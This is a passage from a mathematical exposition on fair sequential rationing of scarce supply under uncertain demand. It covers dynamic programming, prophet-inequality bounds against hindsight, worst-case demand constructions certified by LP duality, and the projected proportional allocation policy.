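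When agent i arrives, the planner needs to know four things: the position i, the history h of earlier demands, the remaining supply s, and the lowest fill rate so far, f. The history matters because it changes the odds of later demands. Let V(i, h, s, f) be the highest expected final minimum that the planner can still reach from that position, just before seeing agent i's demand. Then

V(i, h, s, f) = E[ max V(i + 1, (h, dᵢ), s − x, min(f, x/dᵢ)) | h ],

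where the maximum is over allocations x between 0 and the smaller of s and dᵢ. It sits inside the average because the planner sees dᵢ before choosing x. After the last agent, V is simply f. No stage earns a reward of its own, and the whole payoff comes at the end. The planner fills in a table of V backwards from the last agent, and at each arrival picks the x that attains the maximum.

The table is enormous because the planner needs separate entries for each history of demands. If each demand can take ten values, there can be 10¹⁹ different histories by the time the twentieth agent arrives. The table is small only if few demand sequences are possible, as with the two towns, where only two sequences can occur. A planner who can simulate demand, as epidemiologists can, is able to estimate average future need from samples, but this does not shrink the table.

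#### Independent demands

If demands are independent, past demands don't help predict future ones, so the planner can ignore the history and track only i, s and f. Gao and colleagues describe the best policy in this case for continuous demands with no gaps in their range. If an agent's demand is below that agent's threshold, the planner matches the lowest fill rate so far, which for the first agent means meeting the demand in full. Above the threshold, the planner fills a smaller fraction of the demand. They also prove that, at any stop before the last, at least one possible sequence of future demands gives every remaining agent the same fill rate as the current agent. Otherwise the planner could gain by moving supply between the current agent and later ones.

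Supply and fill rates can still take any value between 0 and 1, so an exact table would have infinitely many entries. Manshadi and colleagues use a grid with steps of size ε. They round each demand up to the next grid point and allow only allocations on the grid. The resulting policy scores at least 1 − 2nε times the true optimum, and the proof has two steps:

- The grid planner can copy an exact planner who starts with only 1 − 2nε of the supply, by rounding each of that planner's allocations up by between ε and 2ε. The n increases together use at most the missing 2nε. Adding at least ε to the allocation makes up for adding at most ε to the demand, because (x + ε)/(d + ε) is never less than x/d when x is at most d.
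- An exact planner with 1 − 2nε of the supply can take the optimal policy for the full supply and shrink every allocation by the factor 1 − 2nε. Every fill rate then shrinks by that factor, and so does the score.

To lose at most a share ε′ of the optimum, the planner sets ε = ε′/(2n). The running time is then of order n⁶(m/ε′)⁵, where m is the larger of 1 and the highest possible demand. This is polynomial, so the method is a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, but the powers are high. For ten agents who never need more than the supply, limiting the loss to 1% takes a grid of about 2,000 steps and some 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. Allowing a loss of 5% reduces the number of operations to about 10¹⁴.

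#### Unstable decisions and the ex-ante score

The program's decisions can be erratic even where it is easy to solve. Manshadi and colleagues show that a small change in demand breaks the two-town tie between all x from 1/2 to 1. If Town 1's demand rises from 4/3 by 1% of the supply, its optimal share is 50.2%. If demand falls by the same amount, the optimal share is 100%. The expected lowest fill rate is about 0.37 in the first case and 0.38 in the second. A relief official would find it hard to explain to Town 1 why its allocation nearly doubled when it needed slightly less.

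After the small rise, the ex-ante score is also only about 3/8. The program optimises only the ex-post score, so it misses an ex-ante score of 7/12 that was achievable with almost no loss in the ex-post score.

Ma and colleagues point out that dynamic programming becomes intractable when the target is the ex-ante score, even if demands are independent. The lowest fill rate so far is no longer enough to summarise the past, because whether a poor result for one town today is acceptable can depend on how that town would have fared under demands that never occurred.

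## Can any policy keep up with an allocator who knows demand in advance?

Manshadi and colleagues prove that for every number of agents n there is a scarcity µ at which no policy can guarantee more than 1/log(n + 1) of the ex-post hindsight optimum, where log is the natural logarithm. This bound tends slowly to zero as n grows.

### A storm that can stop anywhere

The proof extends the two-town example to n towns along a coast. A storm hits the towns in order, starting with the first, and is equally likely to stop after any of them. Each town it hits needs the same amount d, and the others need nothing. On average the storm hits (n + 1)/2 towns, so a scarcity of µ means d = 2µ/(n + 1).

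When town i asks for help, the planner knows that the storm has come this far and nothing more. Only one history of demands can lead to that point, so the planner may as well fix in advance the share yᵢ that town i will receive if the storm reaches it. These shares can add up to at most 1, because the storm may hit every town. If the storm stops after town σ, the lowest fill rate is at most that of town σ, which is y_σ/d. Averaging over the n stopping points gives

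ex-post score ≤ (y₁ + … + yₙ)/(nd) ≤ 1/(nd).

An even split, with every yᵢ equal to 1/n, reaches this limit.

An allocator who knows that the storm will stop after town σ splits the supply among σ towns, giving each a fill rate of 1/(σd) if d is at least 1. The average over the stopping points is Hₙ/(nd), where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is the nth harmonic number. The best policy therefore gets exactly 1/Hₙ of the hindsight optimum. Manshadi and colleagues use log(n + 1) in place of Hₙ, and because it is smaller, their stated limit is higher than the exact ratio. For two towns, their limit is 0.91 and the exact ratio is 2/3, which matches the earlier two-town example.

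| Agents | Scarcity needed for d ≥ 1 | Stated limit, 1/log(n + 1) | Exact ratio, 1/Hₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 25.5 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 500.5 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

### How scarce the supply has to be

The second column of the table matters as much as the last because the proof requires each town to need at least the whole supply. Expected demand µ must therefore be at least (n + 1)/2 times the supply, which is 25.5 times for 50 towns. If µ stays fixed while n grows, each town's need d eventually falls below 1. The hindsight allocator can then meet every need in full when the storm stops early, and it cannot do better than that.

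The hindsight optimum never exceeds 1, because a fill rate never does. A policy with an ex-post fairness guarantee of k scores at least k × min(1, 1/µ), so it also gets at least that share of the hindsight optimum. Manshadi and colleagues' policy, projected proportional allocation, has a k of at least 1/2 for every µ and n. It therefore gets at least half of the hindsight optimum when expected demand is no greater than supply (µ ≤ 1). When expected demand exceeds supply, the guaranteed share falls to 1/(2µ), which is a quarter at µ = 2.

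A more careful argument gives a much better figure. Let B be the best ex-post score any policy can reach for a given demand distribution, and let t ≥ 1. Suppose the planner meets a fraction 1/t of every demand until supply runs out. Everyone gets that fraction whenever total demand D is at most t, so this rule scores at least P(D ≤ t)/t. No policy scores more than B, so P(D ≤ t) ≤ Bt.

The hindsight optimum, E[min(1, 1/D)], equals the integral of P(D ≤ t)/t² over all t from 1 upwards. Between t = 1 and t = 1/B, the inequality limits the integrand to B/t, which contributes at most B log(1/B). Beyond t = 1/B the probability is at most 1, which contributes at most B. Hence

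hindsight optimum ≤ B (1 + log(1/B)).

When µ is at least 1, B is at least 1/(2µ), so the best policy gets at least 1/(1 + log 2µ) of the hindsight optimum. This holds for any number of agents and any correlation between their demands. The storm example shows that no better bound can depend on µ alone. In that example, as n grows with µ fixed, the best score tends to 1/(2µ) and the hindsight optimum tends to (1 + log 2µ)/(2µ), so their ratio tends to the bound.

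| Scarcity µ | Simple guarantee, 1/(2µ) | Sharper guarantee, 1/(1 + log 2µ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.16 |

A planner with half the supply that agents need on average can always achieve 42% of what perfect forecasts would allow. This share gets close to zero only when supply is extremely scarce.

### The gambler and the prophet

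Comparisons of this kind have a long history in optimal stopping theory. A gambler sees n random prizes and must accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. A prophet knows all the prizes and takes the largest. If the prizes are independent, the gambler can always achieve an expected prize of at least half the prophet's, and no larger fraction can be guaranteed. Krengel and Sucheston published this result, the classic prophet inequality, in the late 1970s.

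Dütting and colleagues ask what happens to the inequality when the gambler has to be fair. In their model, agent i has a random value Xᵢ, independent of the other values, and the planner sees it on arrival. The planner gives the agent a share aᵢ of a supply of 1, which produces a utility of aᵢXᵢ. To turn a list of utilities u into a single number, they use α-fair welfare, a family of averages with one parameter:

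W_α(u) = ( (u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n )^(1/(1−α)).

At α = 0, W_α is the ordinary average. As α approaches 1 it becomes the geometric mean, or Nash welfare, and as α grows without limit it becomes the minimum. For utilities of 1 and 4, W_α is 2.5 at α = 0, 2 at α = 1, 1.6 at α = 2 and 1 in the limit. The ex-ante version applies W_α to expected utilities, and the ex-post version takes the expected value of W_α.

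A value X corresponds to 1/d, where d is a demand, so an agent who receives a = x has utility aX = x/d. This equals the fill rate until the demand is met, but the fill rate is capped at 1 and utility is not. An agent who needs a tenth of the supply and receives half of it has a fill rate of 1 but a utility of 5. Hindsight welfare can therefore exceed 1 in this model, and the guarantees that depend on µ do not carry over to it.

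Impossibility results usually carry over to fill rates. Multiplying every value by the same constant leaves the ratio between planner and prophet unchanged, so if the values have an upper limit, one can scale them down until every demand is at least as large as the supply. No agent can then receive more than it needs, so the lack of a cap on each agent's benefit makes no difference.

### Half of hindsight, ex ante

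For the ex-ante score with independent values, Dütting and colleagues prove that the planner can secure exactly half of the prophet's welfare for every value of α. The result for the minimum goes back to Hill and Kennedy in 1990.

The proof starts from the classic prophet inequality. For any choice of weights on the agents, maximising the weighted sum of expected utilities is the gambler's problem with rescaled prizes, so the planner can reach half of the prophet's total. Suppose the prophet can achieve some list of expected utilities, one for each agent, but the planner cannot achieve the list with every entry halved. The lists the planner can achieve form a convex set, because the planner can toss a coin to choose between two policies. Some set of weights would then give the halved list a higher weighted sum than any list the planner can achieve, which contradicts the inequality. The planner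 can therefore match half of any prophet outcome for all agents at once. Because W_α halves when every utility halves, the planner can also reach half of the prophet's W_α.

To see why the planner cannot do better, suppose agent 1 needs 100 times the supply for certain. Agent 2 needs exactly the supply with probability 1%, and otherwise needs so much that no allocation would noticeably raise its fill rate. The prophet gives agent 2 nearly everything in the 1% case and gives agent 1 everything in the other 99%, so each has an expected fill rate of about 0.0099. The planner must decide how much to give agent 1 before knowing agent 2's need, and any supply saved for agent 2 is wasted 99% of the time. The best the planner can do is split the supply in half, which gives each agent an expected fill rate of 0.005.

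Sankararaman, Srinivasan and Xu (2024), in *Promoting External and Internal Equities*, studied the same question in terms of fill rates. Their policies reach half of an upper bound on the hindsight optimum, which they compute with a linear program. They also showed that no policy can guarantee more than about 79% of the hindsight optimum itself. The example with agents 1 and 2 closes the gap between half and 79%, since the planner there gets barely more than half of the hindsight optimum.

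The ex-ante result requires demands to be independent. Sankararaman and colleagues consider n agents with correlated demands. The first k need exactly the supply and the rest need an unlimited amount, with every k from 1 to n equally likely. The prophet gives everything to agent k, so each agent has an expected fill rate of 1/n. Agent i's demand equals the supply with probability (n − i + 1)/n, so to give that agent an expected fill rate of β, the planner must promise it βn/(n − i + 1) of the supply. These shares add up to βnHₙ, so β can be at most 1/(nHₙ), which is 1/Hₙ of the hindsight optimum, as in the storm example.

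### One nth of hindsight, ex post

Sankararaman and colleagues left open whether independent demands would also allow a constant share for the ex-post score. Dütting and colleagues prove that they do not. For every α above 1, the best ratio a planner can guarantee is exactly 1/n, far worse than the limit of 1/log(n + 1) that Manshadi and colleagues obtained with correlated demands.

A planner can easily guarantee 1/n by offering each of the n agents 1/n of the supply, without using forecasts. Even an allocator who knew demand in advance could give an agent no more than the whole supply, so each agent's fill rate is at least 1/n of what it would have been under that allocator. This holds for every sequence of demands, so it also holds for the lowest fill rate and its average.

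The hard part is showing that a planner who knows every distribution cannot guarantee more. An example with two agents shows why this is hard. Agent 1 needs exactly the full supply. Agent 2 needs 100 times the supply with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise.

| Share given to agent 1 | Lowest fill rate if only agent 1 needs supply (1%) | Lowest fill rate if both do (99%) | Ex-post score |
|---|---|---|---|
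| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.00995 |
| 1/101 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Hindsight: 1 or 1/101 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0198 |

The planner scores about 0.01 whether most of the supply goes to agent 1 or to agent 2. Supply given to agent 1 raises the lowest fill rate one for one, but only in the 1% case, while each unit held back for agent 2 raises it by a hundredth in the other 99%. The allocator with hindsight scores about 0.02, because it can give all the supply to agent 1 in the first case and most of it to agent 2 in the second.

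The best policy achieves 0.0100, about half of the hindsight optimum of 0.0198. Scarcity in this example is 1 + 99 = 100, so the deterministic benchmark is 0.01, which the policy matches. The policy therefore appears to fail seriously when compared with the hindsight optimum but not when compared with the deterministic benchmark, although no policy could do better without foresight.

With more agents, the construction repeats the same trade-off with geometrically growing needs. Agent 1 needs the whole supply for certain, and each later agent i needs b^(i−1) times the supply with probability 1 − 1/b and otherwise almost nothing, where b is a large number. If agent i is the last one with a substantial need, the lowest fill rate is at most agent i's share of the supply divided by b^(i−1). The probability that nobody after agent i has a substantial need is 1/b^(n−i), and the planner learns nothing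 about this before deciding agent i's share. The product of 1/b^(i−1) and 1/b^(n−i) is 1/b^(n−1) for every i. The total score is therefore at most 1/b^(n−1), however the planner divides the supply.

The hindsight optimum is the sum over the same n cases, since the prophet doesn't have to choose between them. Each case contributes nearly 1/b^(n−1), because each position later that the last agent arrives makes the case b times more likely but the agent b times harder to serve. The ratio of the planner's value to the prophet's therefore approaches 1/n as b grows. For three agents and b = 100, it is already 0.34.

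If the agents without a substantial need require nothing, scarcity in this construction is exactly b^(n−1). A planner who gives everything to agent 1 scores 1/b^(n−1), so the best ex-post score equals the deterministic benchmark on every such instance.

With ten agents and b = 10, the planner gets at most 12% of hindsight, but the agents' total need averages a billion times the supply. Other constructions would also need severe scarcity, because under the guarantee of 1/(1 + log 2µ), a ratio as low as 1/n requires µ to be at least e^(n−1)/2, which is more than 4,000 for ten agents. The result is therefore of little use for estimating how much a relief agency whose states need two or three times what it has would gain from better forecasts. Its importance is theoretical, because it shows that assuming independent demands does not make hindsight a usable denominator for ex-post guarantees.

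Independence does help when every demand is small. Sankararaman and colleagues show that a policy can reach a share of 1 − ε of the ex-post hindsight optimum if no agent needs more than Kε²/log(1/ε) of the supply, where K is a constant. The sum of many small independent demands rarely strays far from its mean, so knowing the demands in advance helps little. The theorem doesn't give a value for K, so a food bank can't easily check whether its sites are small enough. In a hurricane or a pandemic, demands are neither small nor independent, because a few large and closely linked ones make up most of the total.

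### Less strict ideas of fairness

The drop to 1/n depends on how much weight the planner gives to the worst-off. For α between 0 and 1, one agent's high utility can make up for another's low utility. In this range, Dütting and colleagues find a policy that secures at least e^(−π²/6), or about 19.3%, of the prophet's ex-post welfare for any number of agents.

With hindsight, the best allocation in this range is proportional to Yᵢ = Xᵢ^((1−α)/α). The planner cannot compute the total of these quantities in advance, so the policy gives each agent a fraction of the remaining supply. The fraction is the average of Yᵢ/(Yᵢ + R), where R is a random draw of the total, weighted towards the outcomes in which the prophet does best. This policy almost never runs out of supply. Dütting and colleagues conjecture that the best constant for this range is 1/2, and report that a specialised version of the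 proof gives this constant at α = 1/2.

At α = 1, the planner can match the prophet on every path by splitting the supply evenly. The objective is then the geometric mean of the utilities, which equals the geometric mean of the shares times the geometric mean of the values. The planner controls only the shares, and an even split maximises their geometric mean whatever the values turn out to be. Immediately above α = 1, the guaranteed ratio drops to 1/n.

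This jump is less dramatic than it looks, because the ratio is a worst case over all distributions, and for α only slightly above 1 the proof needs extreme ones. At α = 1.1, the upper limit in the proof comes within about a tenth of 1/n only when b is around 10²². The planner who maximises the lowest fill rate is at the other end of the range of α, where much milder distributions are enough.

### When the planner has only past data

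All of these results assume that the planner knows the distributions, but in practice a food bank has records of earlier rounds. Dütting and colleagues therefore also consider a planner who has only a limited number of samples, or past observations, for each agent.

| Objective | Ex ante, distributions known | Ex ante, samples only | Ex post, distributions known | Ex post, samples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
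| α between 0 and 1 | 1/2 | At least 0.0018 | At least 0.193 | At least 1/(4 × 3^(α/(1−α))) |
| α = 1 | 1/2 | At least 0.0018 | 1 | 1 |
| α above 1 | 1/2 | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n |

The ex-ante constant of 0.0018 requires a number of samples per agent proportional to n log n. For the ex-post score with α below 1, one sample per agent is enough. The planner tosses a coin to choose between two rules. One gives the whole supply to the first agent whose value is at least as high as every sampled value, which works when a single agent accounts for most of the welfare. The other treats the sampled total as the true total and allocates proportionally until the supply runs out. The guarantee is 1/12 at α = 1/2 but only about 1/79,000 at α = 0.9. With any fixed number of samples, the best ratio still falls to 1/n as α approaches 1 from below.

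Not knowing the distributions lowers the guarantee most for the ex-ante score with α above 1. A planner who knows them can secure half the hindsight score, but no finite number of samples guarantees more than 1/n of it. The proof uses one steady agent, whose value is always 1, and n − 1 others whose value is usually 1 but on rare days is extremely high. Those rare days are so valuable that the others need almost none of the ordinary supply, and a planner who knew this would give nearly all of it to the steady agent. If the rare days are rare enough, the samples almost certainly include none of them, and all n agents look the same. The planner then cannot identify the steady agent, who may get only 1/n of the supply.

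A pantry whose demand occasionally drops to almost nothing would have such rare days. In the worst case, past data don't improve on the even split, which guarantees 1/n without any records. The prospects are better when the planner serves the same agents repeatedly. *Online Generalized-Mean Welfare Maximization* studies that setting for the same family of welfare functions and measures performance by regret, the average shortfall from the hindsight optimum, instead of by a ratio.

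## How is the worst-case demand for ex-post fairness built?

No policy can guarantee a fixed share of the hindsight optimum, but a planner can always secure at least half of the deterministic benchmark. Manshadi and colleagues worked out how large that guaranteed share can be for every scarcity µ and every number of agents n. Their upper limit comes from two families of demand distributions on which every policy performs badly. The limit applies even to the optimal online policy, so more computing power cannot get the planner past it.

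Theorem 1 of their paper concerns the ex-post ratio, which is the ex-post score divided by min(1, 1/µ). No policy can guarantee a ratio above

- 1 − nµ/(2(n + 1)) when µ is below 1,
- µ × (1 − nµ/(2(n + 1))) when µ is at least 1 but below (n + 1)/n,
- (n + 1)/(2n) when µ is (n + 1)/n or more.

| Agents | µ = 0.5 | µ = 1 | µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.75 |
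| 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.625 |
| Very many | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Manshadi and colleagues call supply over-demanded when µ is at least (n + 1)/n and under-demanded when µ is lower. This threshold is 2 for one agent and 1.25 for four, and it approaches 1 as n grows.

### Why the limit is lowest at µ = 1

The highest ex-post score that a policy can guarantee is the limit times the benchmark. This score falls linearly in µ, as 1 − nµ/(2(n + 1)), until µ reaches (n + 1)/n, and equals (n + 1)/(2nµ) after that. At µ = (n + 1)/n, it is 1/2 for every n.

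The benchmark stays at 1 until µ = 1 and then starts to fall, at first proportionally faster than the score, while nothing special happens to the score at µ = 1. With four agents, the score is 0.6 at µ = 1, 0.5 at µ = 1.25 and 0.31 at µ = 2, and the benchmark is 1, 0.8 and 0.5. The ratio of score to benchmark therefore rises from 0.6 to 0.625 and stays there.

Manshadi and colleagues conclude that uncertain demand does the most harm when expected demand equals supply (µ = 1). This is true of the ratio, but the worst-off agent can still expect less when expected demand is twice supply (µ = 2).

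At µ = 1 the limit equals 1/2 + 1/(2(n + 1)), and in the over-demanded range it equals 1/2 + 1/(2n). Both fall towards 1/2 as n grows but never reach it.

### An unknown stopping point

When supply is over-demanded, the worst-case distribution is the one from the coastal storm example, which also rules out guaranteeing a fixed share of the hindsight optimum. The storm is equally likely to stop after any agent s, and each agent it reaches needs d = 2µ/(n + 1), so expected total demand is µ. The comparison with hindsight required each agent to need at least the whole supply. Here d only has to be at least 2/n, which is equivalent to µ ≥ (n + 1)/n.

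With four agents and µ = 2, for example, each agent who needs anything needs 0.8, and the total demand is 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 or 3.2 with equal probability. When agent 2 asks for 0.8, the planner knows only that the total is at least 1.6. There is a one in three chance that nobody else will ask, in which case any supply held back is wasted, and a two in three chance that at least one more agent will need a share.

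#### Every policy is a list of n numbers

Only one history of demands leads to each agent's request, so a deterministic policy on this distribution consists of n amounts fixed in advance. A randomised policy may vary the amount it gives agent i, and that amount may depend on earlier coin tosses. Let yᵢ be the average amount that agent i receives if the sequence reaches it. The planner has seen the same demands whether or not the sequence is about to stop, so yᵢ is the same in every scenario that reaches agent i. When all n agents have a need, the amounts add up to at most 1 for every outcome of the coin tosses, so their averages do too. Every policy, random or not, therefore gives a list y₁, …, yₙ with a sum of at most 1.

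Let r_s be the expected lowest fill rate when the sequence stops after agent s. The lowest fill rate among the first s agents is at most agent s's own, so r_s is at most y_s/d. r_s is also at most r_{s−1}, because adding an agent cannot raise the minimum.

### The linear program and its certificate

These conditions form a linear program, which is a problem of maximising a linear expression under linear constraints. With r₀ set to 1, the planner's best case is to

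maximise (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n

subject to

- r_s ≤ y_s/d for every s,
- r_s ≤ r_{s−1} for every s,
- y₁ + … + yₙ ≤ 1,

with every variable at least 0. No real policy can score more than the maximum of this program. Manshadi and colleagues do not solve it directly. Every linear maximisation has a dual, a minimisation problem with one variable for each constraint of the original, and any feasible solution of the dual gives an upper bound on the original's maximum. This fact is known as weak duality.

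Let δ_s be the dual variable for the constraint r_s ≤ y_s/d, γ_s the one for r_s ≤ r_{s−1}, and ω the one for the supply. The dual problem is to

minimise ω + γ₁

subject to

- ω ≥ δ_s/d for every s,
- δ_s ≥ 1/n + γ_{s+1} − γ_s for every s, with γ_{n+1} = 0,

again with every variable at least 0. Manshadi and colleagues choose δ_s = 1/n and γ_s = 0 for every s, and ω = 1/(nd). All the constraints then hold with equality, and the dual objective is 1/(nd) = (n + 1)/(2nµ). Dividing by the benchmark 1/µ gives (n + 1)/(2n), the limit in the theorem.

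A reader can check the certificate by multiplying each constraint of the original program by its dual variable and adding the results:

(r₁ + … + rₙ)/n ≤ (y₁ + … + yₙ)/(nd) ≤ 1/(nd).

Since every γ_s is 0, the rule that r_s never rises with s does not affect the bound. An even split reaches the bound, so the bound is the exact maximum for this distribution.

For the two towns, n = 2 and d = 4/3, so the same inequality becomes (r₁ + r₂)/2 ≤ 3(y₁ + y₂)/8 ≤ 3/8. The bound 3/8 is the best score found earlier and is three quarters of the benchmark.

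Many policies tie for the best score on this distribution. If the list y₁, …, yₙ uses up the supply and never increases, the agent s at which the sequence stops is always among the worst off, so the score is 1/(nd). In the example with four agents, an even split gives a lowest fill rate of 0.3125 in every scenario. First come, first served gives fill rates of 1, 0.25, 0 and 0, and its lowest fill rate also averages 0.3125. The distribution limits the score any policy can guarantee, but it doesn't help a planner choose among policies. First come, first served ties with the best policies here, although its ex-post score can be 0 when demands are certain.

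### Why equal needs and equal odds

Suppose the sequence stops after agent s with probability p_s, and agent s needs d_s if it is reached. A unit of supply promised to agent s raises that agent's fill rate by 1/d_s, but this increase is certain to matter only if the sequence stops after agent s. The planner's incentive to favour agent s is therefore p_s/d_s. If this ratio were larger for one agent than for the others, the planner might exploit the difference, so the worst-case demand makes the ratio equal for all agents.

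The two-town example shows how a planner gains when the odds are uneven. In each row below, µ is 2 and both towns need the same amount when the storm hits them.

| Chance that the storm stops after Town 1 | Need of each town it hits | Best share for Town 1 | Best ex-post score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 1/2 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | Anything from 1/2 to 1 | 0.375 |
| 0.6 | 1.43 | 1 | 0.420 |

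If the storm will probably stop, the planner favors Town 1, which is usually the right choice. If it will probably continue, the planner splits the supply evenly and little goes to waste. The score is lowest when the storm is equally likely to stop or continue and the planner has no reason to prefer either choice.

### Adding a scenario with no demand

When supply is under-demanded, other demand distributions can reduce ex-post fairness further than the plain storm does. With two towns and µ = 1, each town the storm hits needs 2/3 of the supply, so an even split achieves ex-post fairness of 3/4. The theorem's limit at that point is lower, at 2/3.

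Manshadi and colleagues build the worst-case demand from n + 1 scenarios. In one, which has probability 1 − nµ/(n + 1), nobody needs anything. The other n each have probability µ/(n + 1), and in the kth of these, the first k agents each need 2/n and the rest need nothing. Expected total demand is µ.

The linear program changes in two places. The constraint on agent s becomes r_s ≤ ny_s/2, and the objective becomes

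1 − nµ/(n + 1) + (µ/(n + 1)) × (r₁ + … + rₙ),

where the first part is the chance of no demand, in which case every fill rate is 1. The dual solution is δ_s = µ/(n + 1), γ_s = 0 and ω = nµ/(2(n + 1)). Adding ω to the constant in the objective gives 1 − nµ/(2(n + 1)). The benchmark is 1 for µ up to 1, so this is also the limit on the ratio. Between µ = 1 and µ = (n + 1)/n the benchmark is 1/µ, and dividing by it multiplies the limit by µ. That is why the theorem has three cases although there are only two constructions.

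If there is any demand, the minimum fill rate averages at most 1/2, which the planner can achieve by, for example, giving 1/n to each agent that needs 2/n. The bound is therefore the probability of no demand plus half the probability of some demand.

Manshadi and colleagues' introductory example has n = 2 and µ = 1. The sequences (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are equally likely, so each agent needs either nothing or the whole supply. Let x be the amount agent 1 receives if it needs 1. If x is at least 1/2, the lowest fill rate is 1 under (0, 0), x under (1, 0) and 1 − x under (1, 1). These add up to 2, so the score, which is their average, is 2/3. If x is below 1/2, the sum is 1 + 2x, which is less than 2.

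#### Where the probabilities come from

Both constructions follow from one small optimisation. Let P be the probability that anyone needs anything, and let nature set d_s = p_s/c so that every temptation equals the same number c. The planner then gains at most c from the scenarios with demand. Agent s has a need with probability p_s + … + pₙ, so expected total demand is

(1/c) × Σ p_s(p_s + … + pₙ) = (P² + Σ p_s²)/(2c).

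This must equal µ, so c = (P² + Σ p_s²)/(2µ). For a given P, the sum of squares is smallest when every p_s equals P/n, and that is the reason for equal odds. Equal needs follow, because d_s is proportional to p_s. The highest score the planner can reach is then

1 − P + P²(n + 1)/(2nµ).

Nature chooses P to make this as small as possible. Lowering P gives the planner a perfect score more often, but it also makes the remaining scenarios worse because average demand is fixed. The minimum is at P = nµ/(n + 1), which gives needs of 2/n and the under-demanded construction. If µ exceeds (n + 1)/n, that value exceeds 1, so nature sets P = 1 and the scenario with no demand disappears.

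This shows only that the two constructions are the worst of their kind. No distribution of any other kind is worse either, because projected proportional allocation attains the limit for every µ and n.

The limit combines the loss from variation in demand with the loss from not knowing when demand will stop. Comparing the planner with an allocator who has hindsight and faces the same distribution at µ = 1 separates the two. With one agent, the need is 0 or 2 with equal odds, and both score 0.75. The whole loss comes from variation in demand, since there is no later agent to plan for. With two agents, the allocator scores 0.83 and the planner 0.67. With very many agents, total demand is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the allocator scores 0.85 while the planner scores 0.5, so most of the planner's loss comes from not knowing when demand will stop.

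### The same recipe in other problems

The proof has three steps: hide the stopping point, make the temptations equal, and certify the result with a dual solution. Similar proofs exist for other online problems, where decisions also come before the full input is known. *A Unified Approach to Online Allocation Algorithms via Randomized Dual Fitting* (2013) contains one.

In the 2013 paper, items arrive in k bundles for a single buyer with limited capacity. Each bundle is large enough to fill that capacity, each is worth twice as much as the one before, and the sequence may end after any of them. Let c_t be the share of capacity that an algorithm uses on bundle t, where the shares add up to at most 1. If the sequence ends after bundle s, the algorithm earns a fraction of the hindsight optimum equal to the sum of c_t × 2^(t−s) over bundles 1 to s. Solving the resulting linear program shows that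 no algorithm can guarantee more than 2/(k + 1) of the hindsight optimum, which is a half for three bundles and a fifth for nine.

The values double there because the denominator is the hindsight benchmark, which grows with each new bundle. Dütting and colleagues use geometrically growing needs for the same reason. With the deterministic benchmark, the denominator depends only on µ, and equal needs are the worst case.

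Azar, Cohen and Roytman (2016), in *Online Lower Bounds via Duality*, turned the approach into a general method. It starts from a family of input sequences and a linear program of the conditions every algorithm must satisfy. A computer can solve the program for only finitely many sizes, but a formula for a feasible dual solution covers all sizes at once. Such a formula is usually easier to find than a proof that some solution of the original program is optimal. The paper used this method to show that, when there are many dimensions, no online algorithm for packing multidimensional items into bins can guarantee using fewer than about e ≈ 2.72 times the minimum number of bins. The best earlier lower bound was 4/3, and an existing algorithm already achieved e for small items.

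Deriving a limit on every policy from one hard distribution resembles Yao's principle, which the computer scientist Andrew Yao formulated in 1977. To prove that every randomised algorithm does badly on some input, it is enough to find one distribution of inputs on which every deterministic algorithm does badly on average. Yao's principle uses the distribution only in the proof, and the algorithm need not know it. In sequential rationing, the limit holds even though the planner knows the distribution and can tailor a policy to it.

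### What the construction relies on

Under the worst-case distribution, demands are strongly correlated. If one agent has no demand, no later agent has any either. Total demand can reach almost twice its mean.

With many agents, the limit depends heavily on the correlation between their needs. For 100 agents at µ = 1, the limit is 0.505 and each need is 0.02. If each agent kept its own probability of having a need but the draws were independent, expected total demand would still be 1, but its standard deviation would drop from about 0.58 to 0.08. A planner who meets 85% of every need would then have enough supply about 98% of the time and score roughly 0.84.

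Correlation matters much less with two agents. In the two-town example, Town 1's need is certain, so the two demands are independent, and the limit of 3/4 for µ ≥ 1.5 holds without correlation. At µ = 1, suppose agent 1 needs 1.2 with probability 2/3 and agent 2 independently needs 0.6 with probability 1/3. The best ex-post score is then 19/27, or about 0.70, compared with 0.67 for the correlated sequences.

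Adding agents who almost never need anything leaves the two-town example almost unchanged. For µ of 1.5 or more, the best guarantee under independent demands is therefore at most 3/4 for any n above 1, and at least (n + 1)/(2n), the value for arbitrary demands. The construction does not show where in that range it lies. Manshadi and colleagues leave open whether a realistic restriction on the correlation would allow a better guarantee. The question matters most for food banks, because daily shocks to the demand for food tend to be independent across locations, according to Ma and colleagues. Demand during a storm or an epidemic is much closer to the worst case.

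Gao and colleagues assume that demands are positive and independent, but positivity alone would not raise the limit. Replacing each zero demand with a tiny positive one hardly changes µ, and the planner still learns too late that the sequence has stopped. The construction still needs demand that can fall to almost nothing. If total demand never exceeds its mean by more than 25%, a planner who meets the fraction min(1, 1/(1.25µ)) of every need never runs out, and the ex-post ratio is at least 0.8 for any number of agents.

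## Which policy reaches the ex-post limit, and why?

Manshadi and colleagues build projected proportional allocation (PPA), the policy that reaches the limit in Theorem 1, by taking the solution for known demands and replacing total future demand, the only number the planner doesn't know, with its average.

### From known to unknown demand

When demands are known, the planner gives each agent a share of the remaining supply equal to that agent's share of the remaining demand. This maximizes the lowest final fill rate, even after earlier mistakes. Suppose the current agent needs d, later agents need L in total, the planner has s left, and the lowest fill rate so far is f. If the agent receives x, the highest achievable final minimum is the smallest of f, x/d and (s − x)/L. Raising x increases x/d and lowers (s − x)/L, so the planner should make the two equal, which gives x = s·d/(d + L). If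 this exceeds d, the agent receives d.

When demands are uncertain, the planner still sees d but does not know L. PPA uses the mean of L, given all the demands seen so far:

xᵢ = min( dᵢ, sᵢ·dᵢ/(dᵢ + µᵢ₊₁) ), where µᵢ₊₁ = E[ dᵢ₊₁ + … + dₙ | d₁, …, dᵢ ].

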